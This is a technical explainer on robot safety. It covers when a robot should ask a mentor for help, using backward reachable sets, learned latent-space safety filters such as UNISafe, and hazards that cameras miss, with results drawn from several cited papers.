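Time to collision also ignores whether the robot can still avoid the collision. A robot moving towards a wall at 1 metre per second from 3 metres away has 3 seconds until contact, but if it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs only 10 centimetres to stop. With the same brakes, a robot approaching at 30 metres per second from 110 metres away has 3.7 seconds but needs 90 metres to stop. If it waits 2 seconds for the mentor, only 50 metres remain, too few to stop. A threshold of 3.5 seconds would trigger a needless call from the slow robot and no call yet from the fast one.

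Control engineers take the robot's options into account by computing the backward reachable set, which contains all the states from which contact occurs whatever the agent does. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, gives a formal definition, which in words is

{x : for some d and every u, the path from x enters F}

F is the failure set, such as all positions in which the robot touches an obstacle. The robot's actions are u, and d stands for everything outside its control, such as wind or another driver. (Borquez calls the set a backward reachable tube because contact may come at any time up to a chosen limit.)

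The set is easy to compute in one dimension. Suppose a vehicle has stopped x metres ahead on a road with no room to swerve. The robot drives at speed v and can brake at a rate a. It needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so contact is unavoidable when

x < v²/(2a)

At 10 metres per second, with a = 5 metres per second squared, the limit is 10 metres. A robot that calls its mentor only once it is inside this set has called too late, because even a perfect, instant answer could not prevent the crash.

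The robot therefore has to ask earlier. If it keeps its speed during the mentor's delay D, it travels another v·D metres, and the rule becomes

ask as soon as x ≤ v·D + v²/(2a)

With a mentor delay of 2 seconds, the robot asks at 20 + 10 = 30 metres. The robot can't avoid an oncoming vehicle by braking, but it can by pulling onto the verge, which takes 1.5 seconds. At a closing speed of 30 metres per second, the set therefore extends to 45 metres. The mentor's delay adds 60 metres, for a total of 105 metres, the same as the help deadline.

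Borquez derived a similar enlargement for a much shorter delay, the interval between two updates of a robot's controls. The enlarged set contains every state from which the worst possible actions could take the robot into the original set within that interval. Borquez simulated a car steering among four round obstacles, with updates every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. A system that intervened at the original boundary kept the car safe in 5 to 11 of 100 runs, compared with 67 to 86 at the enlarged boundary. The same mathematics could cover a mentor's delay, though the simulations did not include delays that long.

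With longer delays, assuming the worst means calling for help much farther from the hazard. If the robot approaching the stopped vehicle can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, it could reach 16 metres per second while waiting for the mentor. It would then cover 26 metres during the delay and need almost 26 more to stop, so it would have to call at about 52 metres instead of 30. If the designer makes the robot hold its speed while it waits, it can call at 30 metres.

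Other drivers' possible motion is harder to limit in the calculation. Anyone in the opposite lane could swerve into the robot's path, and if the calculation allows for this, every oncoming vehicle triggers a query. With one vehicle every ten seconds, the mentor would receive 360 queries an hour. If the designer assumes that drivers stay in their lanes, these queries stop, but the robot is no longer protected against a driver who drifts across. As a compromise, the robot could predict that each vehicle will continue its present motion, but on the narrow street it would still call for help whenever a driver pulled aside less than 3.5 seconds before predicted contact.

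The worst-case approach has a clearer advantage against a pursuer, because Borquez's full formulation treats the calculation as a game in which d can respond to the robot's actions. The designer still has to assume a maximum speed for the pursuer.

### Safety filters in learned features

So far the calculations have assumed that a designer can specify where the obstacles are and how everything moves. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, approximated the backward reachable set from camera images instead, using the features of a world model. They used it to build a safety filter, a program that checks each proposed action and replaces it if necessary. The filter has three parts:

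1. A classifier ℓ(z) learns from labelled images to give a negative number when the features z show a failure, such as a toppled block.
2. A second network learns a value V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}, where z′ stands for the features that the world model predicts after action a. V is the lowest ℓ the robot will encounter if it acts as well as it can, so a negative V means that failure is unavoidable.
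3. Before each action, the filter predicts the next features and computes their V. If V is above a small margin, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a fallback policy chooses the action that leads to the highest V.

In a simulated driving task for which the group could compute the exact answer, the fallback policy avoided an obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states from which a collision was avoidable. In another simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one failed attempt, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the failure rate from 36% to 20%.

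Such a filter can be overconfident about situations the world model has never seen. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show a predicted path on which a car enters an unfamiliar forbidden region and then jumps back to a safe place. Their system, UNISafe, measures the disagreement u among several networks that predict the next features. It counts a state as a failure if ℓ is negative or if u exceeds a threshold calibrated so that familiar transitions rarely exceed it. The filter therefore avoids states that lead unavoidably to a known failure or to something the model cannot predict.

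Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the stack. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

| | No filter | Filter for known failures | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded safely | 58% | 68% | 72% |
| Failed | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Ran out of time | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Actions replaced by the filter | 0% | 7% | 38% |

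Adding unfamiliarity to the simpler filter prevented a third of the remaining failures but replaced five times as many actions. If each replacement were a call to a mentor, the robot would call for help on more than a third of its actions.

### Whether the features contain the hazard

Neither group's simulations included a hazard that moved independently of the robot. The obstacle in the driving task stood still, and the blocks moved because of the arm's actions. Nakamura and colleagues' world models learned to reconstruct camera images or used a general-purpose image network, so they were more likely to represent a vehicle than features trained on actions are. But a distant vehicle covers so few pixels that omitting it would hardly worsen a reconstruction.

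In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested a safety filter on features that a world model had learned by predicting the next features and inferring the action. A ball moved through a U-shaped maze containing a block that was clearly visible to the camera. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and led to a collision in the other. The filter classified both scenes the same way in every pair.

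The distance between the two scenes' features was typically about 0.001% of the distance between those of dangerous scenes from different pairs. The score in *Never Give Up* ignores any shift below about 9% of its typical distance, so it would almost certainly miss the block too. This is the closest test yet of whether such features retain a hazard the agent does not control, although Mootz and colleagues did not compute a novelty score and their block did not move.

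A separate encoder, trained only on whether actions were safe, distinguished the scenes in 86% of the pairs. The world model distinguished them in only 10% when the same safety labels were added to its training. If examples of the danger are available, a designer may therefore do better to leave the exploration features alone and train a second encoder for the alarm.

The experiment also shows that a filter can meet its average target and still accept a much larger share of one kind of dangerous action. Mootz and colleagues set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of dangerous actions, and all the filters roughly met this target. But the filter on the world model's features accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block, compared with 3% for the filter on the separate encoder. It also refused 30% of safe actions, compared with 16%.

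If the features omit a hazard completely, no later calculation can recover it. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) prove this in *Latent Safety Filters* with a system whose encoder drops a quantity that can grow exponentially. They compare two runs whose features and actions are identical throughout. The system stays safe when the quantity starts at zero but fails when it starts slightly above zero. Any alarm that uses only features and actions must therefore give the same output in both runs. Checking the world model's predictions doesn't help, because the model predicts the features perfectly.

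This also limits the remedy that Cao and Bansal propose for the slippery zone. Their filter becomes more cautious when the observed features differ from the predicted ones. It steered the car away from the obstacle because the slip had changed the features, but a vehicle that the features omit would cause no such difference.

### Hazards that are not objects on a path

Some dangers do not show up in the robot's images. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter had to make the arm lift the pan before the wax rose above 72°C. The filter succeeded in all 20 trials when it had both an ordinary camera and a thermal one, but failed in 85% of trials with the ordinary camera alone. Time to collision would not help here either, because nothing is approaching.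 Black ice, leaking gas and live cables pose the same problem.

In other cases, the camera shows the failure but not what will cause it. Kim and colleagues also had the arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. In more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had predicted less than a 20% chance of one. They then lowered the filter's threshold to let through only about 12% of spills. With this stricter filter, the arm was allowed to pour from an empty bottle in 18% of trials, compared with 60% when the robot also had a touch sensor. Similarly, if the camera cannot show whether the cable holding a hanging load is worn, a cautious robot has to treat every load as if it were about to fall.

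### Combining contact prediction with novelty

Novelty can cover some dangers that contact prediction misses, such as a flooded street. The simplest way to combine the two signals is to call the mentor when either one crosses its own threshold. Unlike the product in *Never Give Up*, this rule doesn't let one low score cancel out a high one. But the false alarms add up. If the contact signal triggers a call in 1% of safe moments and the novelty signal in 2%, the robot may call in as many as 3%.

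The combination catches more hazards only if the two signals fail in different situations. If both use features that omit the vehicle, both miss it. The contact signal therefore needs an input that retains the vehicle, such as radar, a separate encoder trained on collisions, or the uncontrollable part of divided features, if that part represents the vehicle.

UNISafe combines the signals more tightly by treating unfamiliar states as failures to avoid. When Cao and Bansal tested it on a simulated arm and disturbed the timing of its world model, it had the lowest failure rate of the methods they compared. But it classified states as unfamiliar so often that the arm repeatedly stalled. A mentor could reduce the stalling by telling the robot when an unfamiliar situation is harmless and it can continue.

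### A default action while the robot waits

A safety filter has a fallback action ready, so it does not have to wait for anyone. A fallback can also protect a robot whose mentor is slow to reply. In the example of the stopped vehicle, the robot asks for help at 30 metres and brakes fully if it has no answer by the time it is just over 10 metres away. A late reply then delays the robot but doesn't cause a crash.

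Braking early gives the mentor more time here too. If the robot starts slowing by 1.5 metres per second every second as soon as it asks for help, it can wait about 4.1 seconds instead of 2 before it has to brake fully. This gentle braking delays the robot only slightly if the mentor then tells it to continue.

A fallback action has to end somewhere the robot can safely stay. Braking always met this requirement in the maze because only the ball moved. Against an oncoming vehicle, the fallback would have to be pulling onto the verge instead. With the separate encoder and braking as the fallback, the ball reached 72% of the goals that the block did not cut off, the same share as with no filter, and collisions with the block fell from 11% of episodes to 1%. With the world model's features, the filter stopped the ball so often that it reached only 39% of those goals.

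A robot can also recognise that it should act but not have learned what to do. In the wax experiment, the camera-only filter on average intervened before the wax overheated, but its fallback policy usually left the pan on the hotplate. Kim and colleagues then trained the world model to predict thermal images as well, but still gave it only ordinary images as input. The new fallback policy lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although often earlier than necessary. Extra sensors can therefore improve a fallback action even if the robot has them only during training.
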